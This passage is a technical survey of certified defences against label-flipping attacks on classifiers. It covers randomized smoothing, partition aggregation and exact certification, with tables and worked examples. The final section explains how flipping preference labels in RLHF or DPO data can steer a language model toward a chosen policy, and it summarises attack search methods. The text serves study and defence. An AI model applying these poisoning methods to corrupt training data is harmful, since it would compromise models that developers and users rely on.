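| 0.3 | 4 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.1 | 0 | 2 × 10⁻³⁶ |
| 0.01 | 0 | 3 × 10⁻⁹¹ |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸⁵ |

In the table, more noise gives a stronger guarantee for the same vote share, but noise also makes the vote closer. At q = 0.5 the noisy labels are completely random, so the training labels don't affect the vote, whether or not an attacker has flipped them. Rosenfeld and colleagues obtained their best certificates with q between 0.3 and 0.475 for handwritten 1s and 7s, but mostly with q = 0.0001 for photographs of dogs and fish. They suggest that the more easily label flips damage a classifier, the less noise the defender should use.

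### Why sampling cannot establish the vote share

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a deep network, so researchers usually estimate it by sampling. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) uses 100,000 noisy copies of each input to calculate a lower limit on p that holds with 99.9% confidence. When the noise is in the labels, each sample would require training a new classifier.

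Sampling would fail at low noise even if training took no compute. If all 100,000 votes agree, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that 1 − p is below about 0.00007. That bound certifies 50 flips at q = 0.4 but none at q = 0.0001. Certifying a single flip there would require 1 − p to be at most 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, which would take about 2.8 billion unanimous votes to establish.

The table uses 23 flips because an attacker who flips that many labels could change more than 99% of the undefended classifier's predictions on dogs and fish. Certifying a prediction against 23 flips at q = 0.0001 requires 1 − p to be near 10^−184.6, which would take more than 10^185 unanimous votes.

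### Replacing the samples with a formula

Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid sampling by restricting the classifier to ridge regression (least squares with regularisation) on fixed features. The score of a test input is then a weighted sum of the training labels, Σcᵢyᵢ, where the weights are

c = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹h(x).

Here h(x) is the list of k features of the test input, and X holds the features of the training inputs. The classifier predicts 1 if the score is at least ½. With random labels, the score is a sum of n independent random terms, so the Chernoff bound limits the chance that it is far from its average.

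To see how, pick any t > 0. Whenever the noisy score is ½ or less, the quantity exp(t(½ − score)) is at least 1. The probability of such a score is therefore no greater than the average of that quantity. Because the labels are independent, the average is a product,

B(t) = exp(t/2) · Π (average of exp(−tcᵢỹᵢ)),

where ỹᵢ is the noisy label. The factor for a received label of 1 is q + (1 − q)exp(−tcᵢ), and for a received label of 0 it is (1 − q) + q·exp(−tcᵢ). Every positive t gives a valid upper limit on the chance of a vote for 0, so the defender looks for the t that gives the lowest one. Negative values of t limit the chance of a vote for 1 in the same way.

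The full procedure, Algorithm 1 in the paper, has five steps:

1. Compute the matrix X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ once.
2. For each test input, multiply this matrix by the input's features to get the weights c.
3. Find the value t\* that minimises log B(t), with both signs allowed. The function is convex, so Newton's method finds the minimum quickly.
4. Predict 1 if t\* is zero or positive, and 0 if it is negative.
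5. Set p\* to 1 − B(t\*), or to ½ if that is larger. Put p\* into the bound on r and round down.

If B(t\*) is ½ or more, the algorithm still makes a prediction but certifies zero flips. It draws no random numbers, so its certificates cannot fail by chance, unlike those based on sampling. The extra computation per prediction grows only linearly with n.

Step 5 in the published algorithm uses B(|t\*|) where it needs B(t\*). This matters only for predictions of class 0, where t\* is negative. For these predictions, B(|t\*|) is at least 1, because B(0) = 1, log B is convex, and B has its minimum below zero. A program that followed the printed line would therefore certify robustness to zero flips for every prediction of class 0. The error can't produce a false guarantee, and the derivation in the paper's text has the right sign.

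For example, suppose 25 training examples have the same single feature as the test input and all have label 1, with q = 0.1 and no regularisation. Each weight is 1/25, so the score is the share of labels equal to 1. The minimum is at t\* = 54.9, where B is 2.8 × 10⁻⁶, and the bound certifies 3 flips. The prediction actually withstands 12 flips, which leave 13 labels of 1 and 12 of 0.

### Where the certificate loses flips

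In this example, the defender can recover some of the missing flips by calculating the vote exactly or using a tighter bound on r.

| Vote share | Bound on r | Flips certified |
|---|---|---|
| Chernoff | Divergence | 3 |
| Exact | Divergence | 4 |
| Chernoff | Combinatorial | 5 |
| Exact | Combinatorial | 7 |

The combinatorial bound, from Lee and colleagues, is based on the worst function φ that could have produced the observed vote. Its opposing votes fall on the noisy lists that are much more likely under Y′ than under Y, so they count for more once the labels change. If this function keeps its majority under Y′, so does every other function with the same vote share.

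Only the r places where Y and Y′ differ affect this comparison. With r = 7, the noisy lists that match Y′ in all seven places have a total probability of 10⁻⁷ under Y and 47.8% under Y′. The exact opposing share in the example, 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, is enough to cover all those lists and a few others, so the opposing share under Y′ could reach 48.2%, just short of a majority. With r = 8 it could reach 51%, so the bound certifies seven flips.

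Rosenfeld and colleagues found that the combinatorial bound certifies about twice as many flips as the divergence bound for the same vote share. At q = 0.0001, certifying 23 flips would require an opposing vote share near 10⁻⁹² with the combinatorial bound and near 10⁻¹⁸⁵ with the divergence bound. Lee and colleagues calculate their bound with exact large integers because rounding errors could otherwise invalidate the certificate.

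Even the combinatorial bound covers only 7 of the 12 flips, because it assumes nothing about φ. Lee and colleagues measured this kind of shortfall for changes to black-and-white images of digits. With two pixels altered, their certificate guaranteed 77.4% accuracy, while an exhaustive search showed the true figure was 92.6%. Sabanayagam and colleagues call such certificates incomplete, meaning they may underestimate a model's robustness.

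For two classes, however, Algorithm 1 does not need a general bound at all. The value t\* is positive exactly when the average noisy score is above ½, and that average is

(1 − 2q)Σcᵢyᵢ + qΣcᵢ.

The algorithm therefore makes the same predictions as an ordinary ridge classifier with a shifted threshold. Each flip moves the average by a fixed amount, so the defender can use the same greedy sort that works for an SVM with a very small γ to find the exact number of flips a prediction withstands. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* also uses this sort for kernel ridge regression without noise. In the example with 25 labels, the sort gives the correct answer, 12.

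The sort works because the weights in ridge regression do not depend on the labels. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) proves that finding a linear classifier's robustness to changed labels is NP-complete in general, so no efficient method is known. The smoothing argument is more useful as a general method for functions too complicated to analyse directly than as a way to certify ridge regression.

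The shifted threshold can also reduce accuracy when there is no attack. If the weights sum to 1, as in the example, the threshold stays at ½. If regularisation shrinks their sum to 0.8 and q = 0.4, a test input needs an original score of 0.9 for the algorithm to predict class 1. Labels of −1 and +1 with a threshold of zero would avoid this, because noise would shrink every average score towards zero without changing its sign.

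### More than two classes

With K classes, the defender again changes each label with probability q and picks one of the other K − 1 classes at random. The certificate becomes

r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − Kq/(K − 1)) log(q/((1 − q)(K − 1)))),

which is the earlier formula when K = 2. Rosenfeld and colleagues calculate a Chernoff bound for every pair of classes. They predict the class whose worst pairing gives the strongest guarantee, and use that pairing for p. A certificate above zero therefore shows that the predicted class would win a head-to-head vote against each other class. This class need not be the one with the most votes when all the classes compete at once.

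*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* describes this multi-class method but gives the two-class formula for r. With ten classes and q = 0.1, that formula would certify about 2.2 times as many flips as the proof supports.

### What the certificate promises

If a prediction is certified for r flips, the smoothed classifier would have made the same prediction from the original labels, provided an attacker flipped at most r of them. The defender can calculate this guarantee from the possibly corrupted labels because the divergence between Y and Y′ is the same in both directions. The guarantee also covers accidental labelling errors, as long as errors and flips together total no more than r.

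A certified prediction can still be wrong. As Rosenfeld (2020) writes in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, "if it's wrong, it would have been wrong anyways". A classifier that gives every input the same answer withstands any number of flips, but it is wrong half the time if there are two equally common classes. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier classifies correctly and certifies against at least r flips.

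Each certificate covers one prediction, so a person refused a loan by the classifier can learn whether r false labels could have caused the refusal. The calculation gives r, but the defender still has to judge whether an attacker could have flipped more labels than that.

The proof needs an extra step because it concerns the true majority vote, while Algorithm 1 predicts from the sign of t\*. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that the two can differ when the Chernoff bound is too weak to determine the majority, and this could happen on the unflipped labels even if it does not happen on the received ones. The guarantee still holds, because to change the sign of t\* the attacker has to move the average score across ½, which takes a divergence of at least −log B(t\*). Whenever B(t\*) is below ½, as any certificate above zero requires, that divergence is more than the certificate allows.

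### Settings that depend on the labels

The proof compares the outputs of one function φ on two lists of labels. Everything else that affects the prediction must be the same for both lists, including the features, the noise q and the regularisation strength λ.

Learning the features from poisoned labels would invalidate the certificate, because flips would then change the features as well as the labels. Rosenfeld and colleagues warn only that it "could degrade performance", but their experiments avoid the problem by using features from other sources. To tell 1s from 7s, they trained a network on the other eight digits. For dogs and fish, they trained one on ImageNet after removing every picture labelled as a dog or a fish. For CIFAR-10, they used a method that learns from images without labels. Poor features reduce accuracy and the number of certified flips but leave the certificates valid.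 Using the digit and ImageNet networks assumes that the attacker could not alter the labels they were trained on.

The rule for λ breaks the requirement, because it uses the labels. Rosenfeld and colleagues set

λ = (1 + q) · σ̂² · kκ/(2n),

where k is the number of features and κ is the condition number of XᵀX, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. The remaining factor, σ̂², is the sum of squared errors of an unregularised fit to the labels, divided by n − k.

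Algorithm 1 takes one value of λ as given and uses it for every noisy list. If the defender recalculated λ for each list, the general proof would still apply, but the weights would vary from list to list and the Chernoff calculation would be invalid. If the fixed value comes from the received labels, the certificate shows only that the prediction would stay the same under other labels with λ held at that value, but training on the unflipped labels would have produced a different λ.

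A constructed example with 100 training examples and two features shows that this can make a certificate false. Twenty-five examples have features (1, 0) and label 1. The other 75 have features (0, 0.0019), and all but one have label 0. With q = 0.1, the rule sets λ to about 10. A test input with features (1, 0) gets a score of 0.71, and the classifier predicts 1.

An attacker now flips four of the zeros in the second group. These labels have no weight in the prediction for this test input, but the flips worsen the unregularised fit and raise λ to about 48. The score falls to 0.34, so the prediction changes to 0. With λ at 48, the score stays below ½ whatever the 25 relevant labels are, so every noisy vote is for 0. Four flips changed the prediction, but the algorithm certifies the new one against any number of flips.

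The example depends on one feature being about 500 times smaller than the other, which makes the condition number very large. It shows that the guarantee can fail, but provides little evidence of how often certificates would be false in practice. The published certificates remain valid for a classifier whose λ is a constant that happens to equal the value used, but a defender who applies the rule to labels that may already contain flips does not get the same guarantee.

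The simplest fix is to choose λ from separate, trusted data. Without such data, a defender can compute a range that must contain the λ that the unflipped labels would give, because r flips change the square root of the sum of squared errors by at most √r. The certificate then holds if every λ in that range gives the same prediction and certifies it for at least r flips. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest tuning q to get the largest bound, but tuning it on the received labels lets the attacker influence q too.

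### Altered inputs

Rosenfeld and colleagues also describe their method as the first certified defence against clean-label attacks, but the proof covers only changed labels. Flipping a label changes one term of the sum Σcᵢyᵢ, whereas altering an input changes a row of X and, through (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹, can change the weight of every training example.

A certificate against one label flip would not cover changes to a training point's features. No single flip reverses the classifier trained on the four points at −2, −1, 1 and 2. But if the attacker moves the point at 2 to −5 and leaves its label at 1, the least-squares slope falls from 0.6 to −0.03, and every prediction reverses. The pixel attack on the dog and fish classifier showed that an image can move this far in feature space and still look the same.

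Rosenfeld's article relies on the same distinction to justify learning features without labels, since a label-flipping attack cannot modify the inputs. A clean-label attack can, so it could also corrupt the features.

Smoothing can protect against altered inputs if the defender adds noise to the inputs instead of the labels. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, add random noise to all the training images, clean them up with a diffusion model (a network trained to remove noise), and train a classifier on the result. They repeat this with fresh noise and take a majority vote. The certificate holds up to a limit on the total size of the changes to the training images, not on the number of changed labels. Hong and colleagues say their method is the first to certify non-trivial robustness to clean-label poisoning, which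 conflicts with the earlier claim by Rosenfeld and colleagues.

Without the least-squares shortcut, Hong and colleagues had to estimate the vote by sampling. They trained 10,000 classifiers on CIFAR-10 at 15 seconds each, or about 1.7 days on one graphics processor. Accuracy on clean test images ranged from 92% with little noise to 58% with the most.

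## How many flips can be guaranteed against

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested their smoothed classifier on five data sets. On the photographs of dogs and fish, it classified 81.3% of the test images correctly with predictions that were guaranteed not to change if an attacker flipped up to 23 training labels. With 23 flips, an attacker can reverse more than 99% of an undefended classifier's predictions. The table gives their best certified accuracies for some other numbers of flips. All of these guarantees assume that the flips did not change the regularisation strength λ.

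| Training data | Labels | Flips | Share of labels | Noise q | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs and fish | 1,800 | 25 | 1.4% | 0.0001 | 80.8% |
| Dogs and fish | 1,800 | 100 | 5.6% | 0.0001 | 51.7% |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 13,007 | 500 | 3.8% | 0.3 | 74.7% |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 13,007 | 2,000 | 15.4% | 0.475 | 63.8% |
| All ten digits | 60,000 | 100 | 0.2% | 0.0125 | 52.1% |
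| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 100 | 0.2% | 0.012 | 62.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 200 | 0.4% | 0.012 | 44.9% |
| Film reviews | 25,000 | 100 | 0.4% | 0.01 | 53.9% |

A classifier that always gives the same answer would score about 50% on two classes and about 10% on ten, no matter how many labels are flipped. The 44.9% for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, is therefore a much better result than the 53.9% for film reviews, which is barely above the two-class baseline. At 200 flips, certified accuracy on film reviews falls to 48.0%.

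The film-review figures are also less certain than they look. At q = 0.01, every published value is a multiple of 1/102 (53.9% is 55/102), which suggests that Rosenfeld and colleagues certified only 102 of the 25,000 test reviews. A sample that small gives a standard error of about five percentage points. The features were weak too, because they represented each review as an average of general-purpose word vectors, and most words in a review have little to do with whether the writer liked the film.

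Poor features also explain the low figure for all ten digits, where the classifier was both correct and certified against a single flip on only 57% of test images. For 1s and 7s, Rosenfeld and colleagues had taken features from a network trained on other digits. They could not do this with all ten digits under attack, so they used 30 statistical components of the pixels instead.

For CIFAR-10, the paper reports 50% certified accuracy at up to 175 flips with a noise level of q = 0.12. This is probably a misprint for 0.012, because in the paper's detailed results, certified accuracy falls to 50% at about 175 flips for q = 0.012, but is already down to 30.2% at 200 flips for q = 0.1.

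### The price of more noise

The best noise level depends on how many flips the defender wants to withstand, as the results for 1s and 7s show:

| Noise q | 1 flip | 100 flips | 500 flips | 1,000 flips | 2,000 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 94.0% | 89.2% | 74.7% | 57.3% | 40.9% |
| 0.4 | 86.6% | 82.5% | 71.5% | 62.8% | 50.7% |
| 0.45 | 78.6% | 75.4% | 70.0% | 65.6% | 59.5% |
| 0.475 | 72.9% | 71.2% | 68.7% | 66.7% | 63.8% |

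With q = 0.475, certified accuracy falls by only nine points as the number of flips rises from one to 2,000, but at one flip it is 21 points lower than with q = 0.3. A defender has to choose q before knowing how many labels an attacker will flip.

Noise also lowers ordinary accuracy. Rosenfeld and colleagues report 94.5% for their classifier on 1s and 7s, compared with 99.1% for an undefended network. Part of the drop probably comes from an avoidable shift in the threshold, which occurs when regularisation is used with labels of 0 and 1. If the weights sum to 0.95, the score needed for class 1 is 0.54 at q = 0.3 and 0.98 at q = 0.475. Without regularisation, accuracy was almost 100%, which fits this explanation, but the classifier certified far fewer flips.

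The best noise level differs even more between data sets. At q = 0.3, each noisy copy of the digit labels contains about 3,900 random flips, and the vote is still usually correct. The same noise level would make the vote nearly random on dogs and fish, where a few flips can overturn a prediction. At q = 0.0001, about 83% of the noisy copies of the 1,800 dog and fish labels contain no flips, and the certificate then depends on showing that opposing votes are extremely rare. Certified accuracy at 100 flips was still rising as q fell from 0.001 to 0.0001, but the high-precision arithmetic became too slow below that level, so the best q for this data set may be even lower.

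### Between the certificate and the attack

A certificate gives a lower bound on the number of flips a prediction can withstand, and a successful attack gives an upper bound. If a certificate covers 100 flips and the best known attack needs 300, the true maximum could be anywhere from 100 to 299.

Comparisons between defended and undefended classifiers usually set a lower limit on the defended classifier's worst-case accuracy against an upper limit on the undefended one's. At 500 flips on 1s and 7s, the certified accuracy of 74.7% is well above the 46.7% that the undefended network scored under attack, so the defence clearly helps. At 100 flips, the certified accuracy of 89.2% is slightly below the undefended network's 91.6%. The defended classifier may still be more robust at 100 flips, because a stronger attack could lower the undefended network's accuracy, but these results do not show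 that it is.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also attacked their own classifier by flipping the labels with the largest weights in the prediction. On 1s and 7s, accuracy under this attack was less than ten points above the certified accuracy, and the gap shrank with less noise. They expected the true robustness to be closer to the accuracy under attack than to the certified accuracy. For two classes and a fixed λ, flipping the most harmful labels first is the best possible attack, so the gap exists entirely because the certificate is loose.

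### One flip, one vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the training labels among k models instead of adding noise to them. They train each model only on its own share and let the models vote, a method called partition aggregation. Each label goes to exactly one model, so a flip can change at most one vote.

Suppose class c wins with n_c votes. Each model that switches from c to a rival c′ narrows the gap by two votes, so the prediction is safe against

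r = ⌊(n_c − max(n_c′ + [c′ < c])) / 2⌋

flips, where the maximum is over all the rival classes. The term [c′ < c] is 1 if the rival has the lower class number and 0 otherwise, because ties go to the lower number. With 1,000 models, suppose class 3 gets 700 votes and its closest rival, class 5, gets 200. The certificate covers (700 − 200)/2 = 250 flips, after which the two classes would tie at 450 and class 3 would still win. If the rival were class 2, it would win the tie, so the certificate would cover only 249. Even a unanimous vote of k models cannot give a certificate for more than k/2 flips.

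The proof requires that the labels not affect which model gets which example. Levine and Feizi sort the images by their pixel values and assign them to the models in turn. They also fix the order of the training data and the random seed for each model, so that a model whose labels have not changed always casts the same vote.

With 1,000 models, each one gets only 50 of CIFAR-10's labels. To learn from so few, the models share features that a network has learned from all the images without any labels. These are the results for CIFAR-10, where the median is the number of flips at which certified accuracy falls to 50%:

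| Models | Median flips certified | Accuracy of the vote | Average accuracy of one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 90.9% | 89.1% |
| 250 | 124 | 90.3% | 86.3% |
| 1,000 | 392 | 89.0% | 75.8% |

With 50 and 250 models, the median guarantee is at or just below the ceiling of k/2, so the number of models limits the guarantee more than their disagreements do. The 1,000 models took about 5.5 hours to train on one graphics processor, not counting the time spent on the shared features.

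Rosenfeld and colleagues reached 175 flips on CIFAR-10 by the same measure, using features from the same learning method. This comparison is fairer than the one on all ten digits, where Levine and Feizi used features from a deep network and Rosenfeld and colleagues used simple components of the pixels. On the digits, Levine and Feizi certified a median of 645 flips with 3,000 models and kept 93.9% accuracy.

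Flips can affect only slightly more models when the labels are divided into separate shares than when each model gets a random subset. If each model sees 50 of 60,000 labels, 200 flips affect at most 16.7% of separate shares and an expected 15.4% of random subsets. With separate shares, however, the certificate needs no sampling and cannot fail by chance.

Levine and Feizi also certify against an attacker who inserts or deletes whole examples, which covers altered images too. Against this attacker, the models can't share features, because the attacker could corrupt the images used to learn them. With 50 models on CIFAR-10, the median guarantee drops to nine insertions or deletions, and accuracy falls to 70.2%.

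### When labels only name the groups

The largest guarantee comes from a special case in which Levine and Feizi split images of 1s and 7s into two clusters without looking at the labels, then used the 13,007 labels only as votes on which cluster to call "1". The classifier was 95.5% accurate, and every correct prediction was certified to stay the same under up to 5,952 label flips, or 45.8% of the labels.

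The size of the certificate implies that about 550 labels disagree with the cluster their image falls in. An attacker who flips slightly more than 5,952 labels can swap the names of the clusters and reverse every prediction. The method works because 1s and 7s form two natural groups, so very little is left to learn from the labels, but few tasks have classes that separate so easily.

When labels are scarce, partition aggregation can leave each model with too few to learn from. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network using their links as well as their features. On Cora-ML, a citation network with seven classes of papers, dividing the labels among 281 models gives each model an average of four labels, fewer than the number of classes. With 80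 models, accuracy was still only about 40%, compared with 78.8% for one model trained on all the labels.

Their remedy is for each model to generate labels for other nodes. The model spreads its few real labels along the graph's links, trains on the result, and adds its most confident predictions to its training set. A flipped label may now lead to many wrong generated ones, but only within one model, so the certificate still holds. Gosch and colleagues report that this consistently improved the guarantees and kept ordinary accuracy competitive.

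### Exact answers for very wide networks

Partition aggregation assumes that one flip can change a model's vote. A model trained on thousands of labels may withstand many flips, but finding out how many requires analyzing its internals.

Sabanayagam and colleagues did this for neural networks by way of SVMs. An extremely wide network trained with the hinge loss and suitable regularisation behaves like an SVM that uses the neural tangent kernel. This kernel measures the similarity of two inputs by the inner product of the gradients of the network's outputs on them, averaged over random starting parameters. Two inputs are similar if a training step on one would also change the output on the other. Their method, LabelCert, uses a mixed-integer linear programme to find the worst flips against this SVM. On a small social network of karate club members, it found a single flip that cut a graph neural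 network's accuracy by 50%.

LabelCert can also certify a whole test set together. Suppose an attacker can reverse any one of ten predictions with one flip, but needs a different flip for each. If we certify each prediction separately, none can be guaranteed against one flip, and certified accuracy is zero. But the victim trains only once, on one set of labels, so an attacker with one flip can reverse only one prediction, and the other nine stay the same. Smoothing and partition aggregation certify each prediction separately, so their certified accuracies can greatly understate resistance to an indiscriminate attack. Using the collective certificate, Sabanayagam and colleagues found that extra flips often did little further damage at intermediate budgets.

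The mixed-integer programme is practical only for a few hundred labels. ScaLabelCert, one of two methods in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026), removes this limit by regularising the SVM so strongly that every training point gets the maximum weight γ, whatever the labels are. This is guaranteed if γ Σⱼ|K(xᵢ, xⱼ)| is at most 1 for every training point i. When every weight is γ, greedy flipping is the optimal attack.

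Suppose a test input's score is the sum of the terms yᵢK(x, xᵢ), and these are 5, 4, 3, 1 and −3, which add up to 10. Flipping a label subtracts twice its term, so flipping the first label leaves 0 and flipping the second as well leaves −8. Reversing the prediction takes two flips, because even flipping the label with the largest term only brings the score to 0. For 50,000 labels, the method only has to sort 50,000 numbers for each rival class.

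On CIFAR-10, a single SVM of this kind had non-trivial certified accuracy at up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels. Levine and Feizi's 1,000 models cannot certify any prediction against more than 500 flips.

### Fewer, sturdier models

EnsembleCert, the other method in the paper, combines exact certificates for the separate models into one for their vote. Suppose eight of ten models vote for class A and two for class B, with ties going to A. The formula for partition aggregation certifies three flips, because four models must switch from A to B for B to win. If each of the eight models switches only after 20 flips, switching four takes 80, so the prediction withstands 79. When some models take more flips to switch than others, EnsembleCert finds the combination that needs the fewest flips by solving a version of the knapsack problem.

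The paper's main comparison uses kernel regression (least squares with a kernel) instead of SVMs. With strong regularisation (λ = 100) on CIFAR-10, the median number of certified flips was 219 with ten models and 173 with 1,000. On all ten handwritten digits, the figures were 356 with 12 models and 82 with 1,200. With the strongly regularised SVMs, the number of models made little difference on CIFAR-10 until there were so many that one flip could change a model's vote.

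Large ensembles are still useful. Levine and Feizi's 1,000 models certified a median of 392 flips over all test images, whereas the 219 is a median over correctly classified images only, a more lenient measure. With weak regularisation (λ = 0.01), the median again rose almost in proportion to the number of models. Dividing the labels seems to help when the individual models are fragile but to reduce overall robustness when they are already robust.

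The certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks. If a finite network's narrowest layer has w units, its output differs from the SVM's by at most on the order of ln(w)/√w, with high probability. Making the network 100 times wider shrinks this bound by less than a factor of ten. A prediction with a score near zero could therefore change after fewer flips than the certificate allows.

The model called a neural network in the CIFAR-10 experiment has one hidden layer and no non-linear activation, so it computes only a linear function of features learned beforehand without labels. Rosenfeld and colleagues, and Levine and Feizi, also certified linear classifiers on such features for CIFAR-10. None of these results covers a deep network that learns its features from the labels under attack.

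### Guarantees about average error

An older kind of guarantee limits the average error over all test inputs. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, consider a defender who discards training points far from the centre of their labelled class and then trains an SVM. The attacker adds points of any kind, up to a share ε of the original number, but cannot change existing ones. For any parameters θ, the worst-case test loss is approximately at most

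(average loss on the clean data) + ε × (largest loss on any point the filter would let through).

The method searches for the θ that minimizes this upper limit by repeatedly finding the worst permitted point and then adjusting the model to it. These points form an actual attack, which tests how tight the limit is.

The limit is approximate because it assumes that test loss is close to training loss on clean data and that the filter does not discard clean points that matter to the model. A pointwise certificate needs neither assumption because it compares two training runs on the same inputs.

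Steinhardt and colleagues assumed a filter that knew the true class centres and an attacker who added 30% extra points. They certified an error of at most 7% on images of 1s and 7s and 10% on images of dogs and fish. None of their attacks on these two datasets pushed the error above 4%. On film reviews, 3% extra points were enough to raise the error from 12% to 23%, because the many irrelevant word features let the attacker add harmful points that looked ordinary.

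The 7% guarantee depends on knowing the true class centres, which a real defender has to estimate from the poisoned data. An attacker who added 30% extra points could then shift those estimates and raise the error on 1s and 7s to 40%. The guarantee also doesn't identify which inputs make up the 7%.

### The best any learner can do

Learning theorists study the lowest error that any method can guarantee against a targeted attack. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who sees the training data and the test example, then changes a share η of the training examples (*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*). The lowest achievable error depends on η and on the VC dimension d of the rules the learner can choose from, which is the largest number of inputs that those rules can label in every possible way. Earlier work had shown that if one of the rules is perfect, this error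 is proportional to dη. Chornomaz and colleagues show that if no rule is perfect, the lowest achievable excess over the best rule's error is about √(dη), ignoring logarithmic factors.

The second case is harder because some inputs have no certain answer. In the simplest example, the training data are n recorded coin tosses, and the learner must predict one more. All the examples have the same input, so the attacker can only change labels.

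A learner that predicts the majority outcome is highly vulnerable to label flips. In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads is within 150 of 5,000 about 99.7% of the time. An attacker who knows the next toss and can change 151 records (1.5%) can therefore almost always make the majority the opposite of that toss, so that the learner predicts wrongly. A random guess would be wrong half the time. Earlier work had proved that every deterministic learner has this weakness.

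The learner can limit the attacker's influence by drawing a threshold at random between ½ − √η and ½ + √η, and predicting heads if the recorded share of heads is above it. The attacker can then change the prediction only if the true share falls within η of the threshold, which has a probability of at most about √η, or 12% for η = 1.5%. Seeing the threshold in advance does not help the attacker, because the tosses do not depend on it. A wider range would protect better against the attacker but cause more mistakes on slightly biased coins. For general classes of rules, Chornomaz and colleagues choose a rule at random, with a probability that falls exponentially as the rule's training error rises.

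Smoothing with a Chernoff bound and partition aggregation are both deterministic, so this weakness applies to them too. Their certificates still hold, because when an input is close to a toss-up, the vote is also close and the certificate covers few flips or none.

The theory describes the worst-case data for a given class of rules, and real data can be much less vulnerable. Rosenfeld and colleagues used 50 features to tell 1s from 7s, so d is about 50 for their linear classifier. With 500 flips, η is 3.8% and dη is about 1.9. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so, leaving aside constant factors, the theory gives no guarantee against that many flips. The smoothed classifier still had a certified accuracy of 74.7%.

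## Flipped preferences in the training of language models

Developers train language models partly on preference labels. Each label records which of two answers to the same prompt a person preferred. Swapping the preference is a label flip in a logistic model, so much of the mathematics of ordinary classifiers still applies. But the model is usually a very large network, and honest annotators often disagree about the right label.

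### From two answers to a logistic loss

Suppose an annotator compares answers a and b to a prompt s. The label y is +1 if the annotator marks a as better and −1 if they mark b. The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons, gives every answer a hidden reward u. It sets the probability that the annotator chooses a at σ(u(s, a) − u(s, b)), where σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

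In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to minimise the total of

log(1 + exp(−y·f)), where f = u(s, a) − u(s, b).

This is the logistic loss, with the difference in reward as the score. The developers then train the language model to give answers with high rewards, while penalizing it for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the same language model before this stage.

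Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two stages. If the penalty has strength β, the ideal model gives answer a a probability π(a|s) proportional to π_ref(a|s)·exp(u(s, a)/β), where π_ref is the reference model's probability. Solving for the reward gives β·log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when we subtract one answer's reward from the other's, which leaves

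f = β[log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) − log(π(b|s)/π_ref(b|s))].

Developers can put this f into the logistic loss and train the language model directly. In both methods, flipping a label adds y·f to the loss.

### One flip in a simplified model

Most proofs about flipped preferences concern log-linear policies. A policy assigns probabilities to answers, and a log-linear policy gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(θᵀψ(s, a)), where ψ(s, a) is a fixed list of features describing the answer. If d = ψ(s, a) − ψ(s, b), the score is β(θᵀd − c), where c depends only on the reference model. DPO then becomes logistic regression with inputs βd and a fixed offset.

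Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) prove in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* that flipping one preference changes the gradient of this loss by yβd, whatever the parameters are. The corresponding change in ordinary logistic regression is yx.

The result gives an exact test of whether a set of flips leads to a chosen policy. Suppose an attacker wants training to end at the parameters θ\*, and let g be the gradient of the clean training loss there. The flips succeed exactly when the shifts they cause in the gradient at θ\* add up to −g, because the regularised loss has only one minimum. The test needs no approximation because θ\* is fixed in advance, whereas influence functions have to predict where the flips will move the clean model. Deciding whether any suitable set of flips exists is still NP-hard in general.

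If no feature vector is longer than 1, each shift is at most 2β long, so the attacker needs at least ‖g‖/(2β) flips. Yang and colleagues remark that a smaller β weakens each flip, so cancelling a given g may take more flips. However, the part of g that comes from the data also contains the factor β, so lowering β protects the model less than the formula implies.

The directions of the shifts matter too. Ten shifts of length 1 can add up to a length of 10 if they all point the same way, but to no more than 4.4 if the cosine between any two is at most 0.1. This kind of bound gives a certificate that no set of r flips can reach a particular target, but it does not rule out other kinds of harm.

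Yang and colleagues tested two search methods on the Stanford Human Preferences data (SHP), which records preferences between forum answers. They defined a target policy by flipping seven of 50 comparisons, and both methods found those seven. The retrained policy was about 0.012 from the target and 0.224 from the clean policy. Because the target was built to be reachable with seven flips, the test does not show how many an attacker would need to reach a policy chosen for its harm.

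For a neural network, a flip still changes the gradient by an exact amount, but that amount depends on the current parameters. Even if the shifts cancel the gradient at the target parameters, training may still end elsewhere because the loss may have other minima. In RLHF with a linear reward model, the shift is again constant, but the policy also depends on the second stage of training.

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, a 2025 theoretical paper, considers attackers who add new comparisons, whereas an attacker who flips labels can use only the existing ones. According to Yang and colleagues, the paper shows that the number of added comparisons must grow in proportion to the size of the original data set.

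### The fewest flips that steer a model

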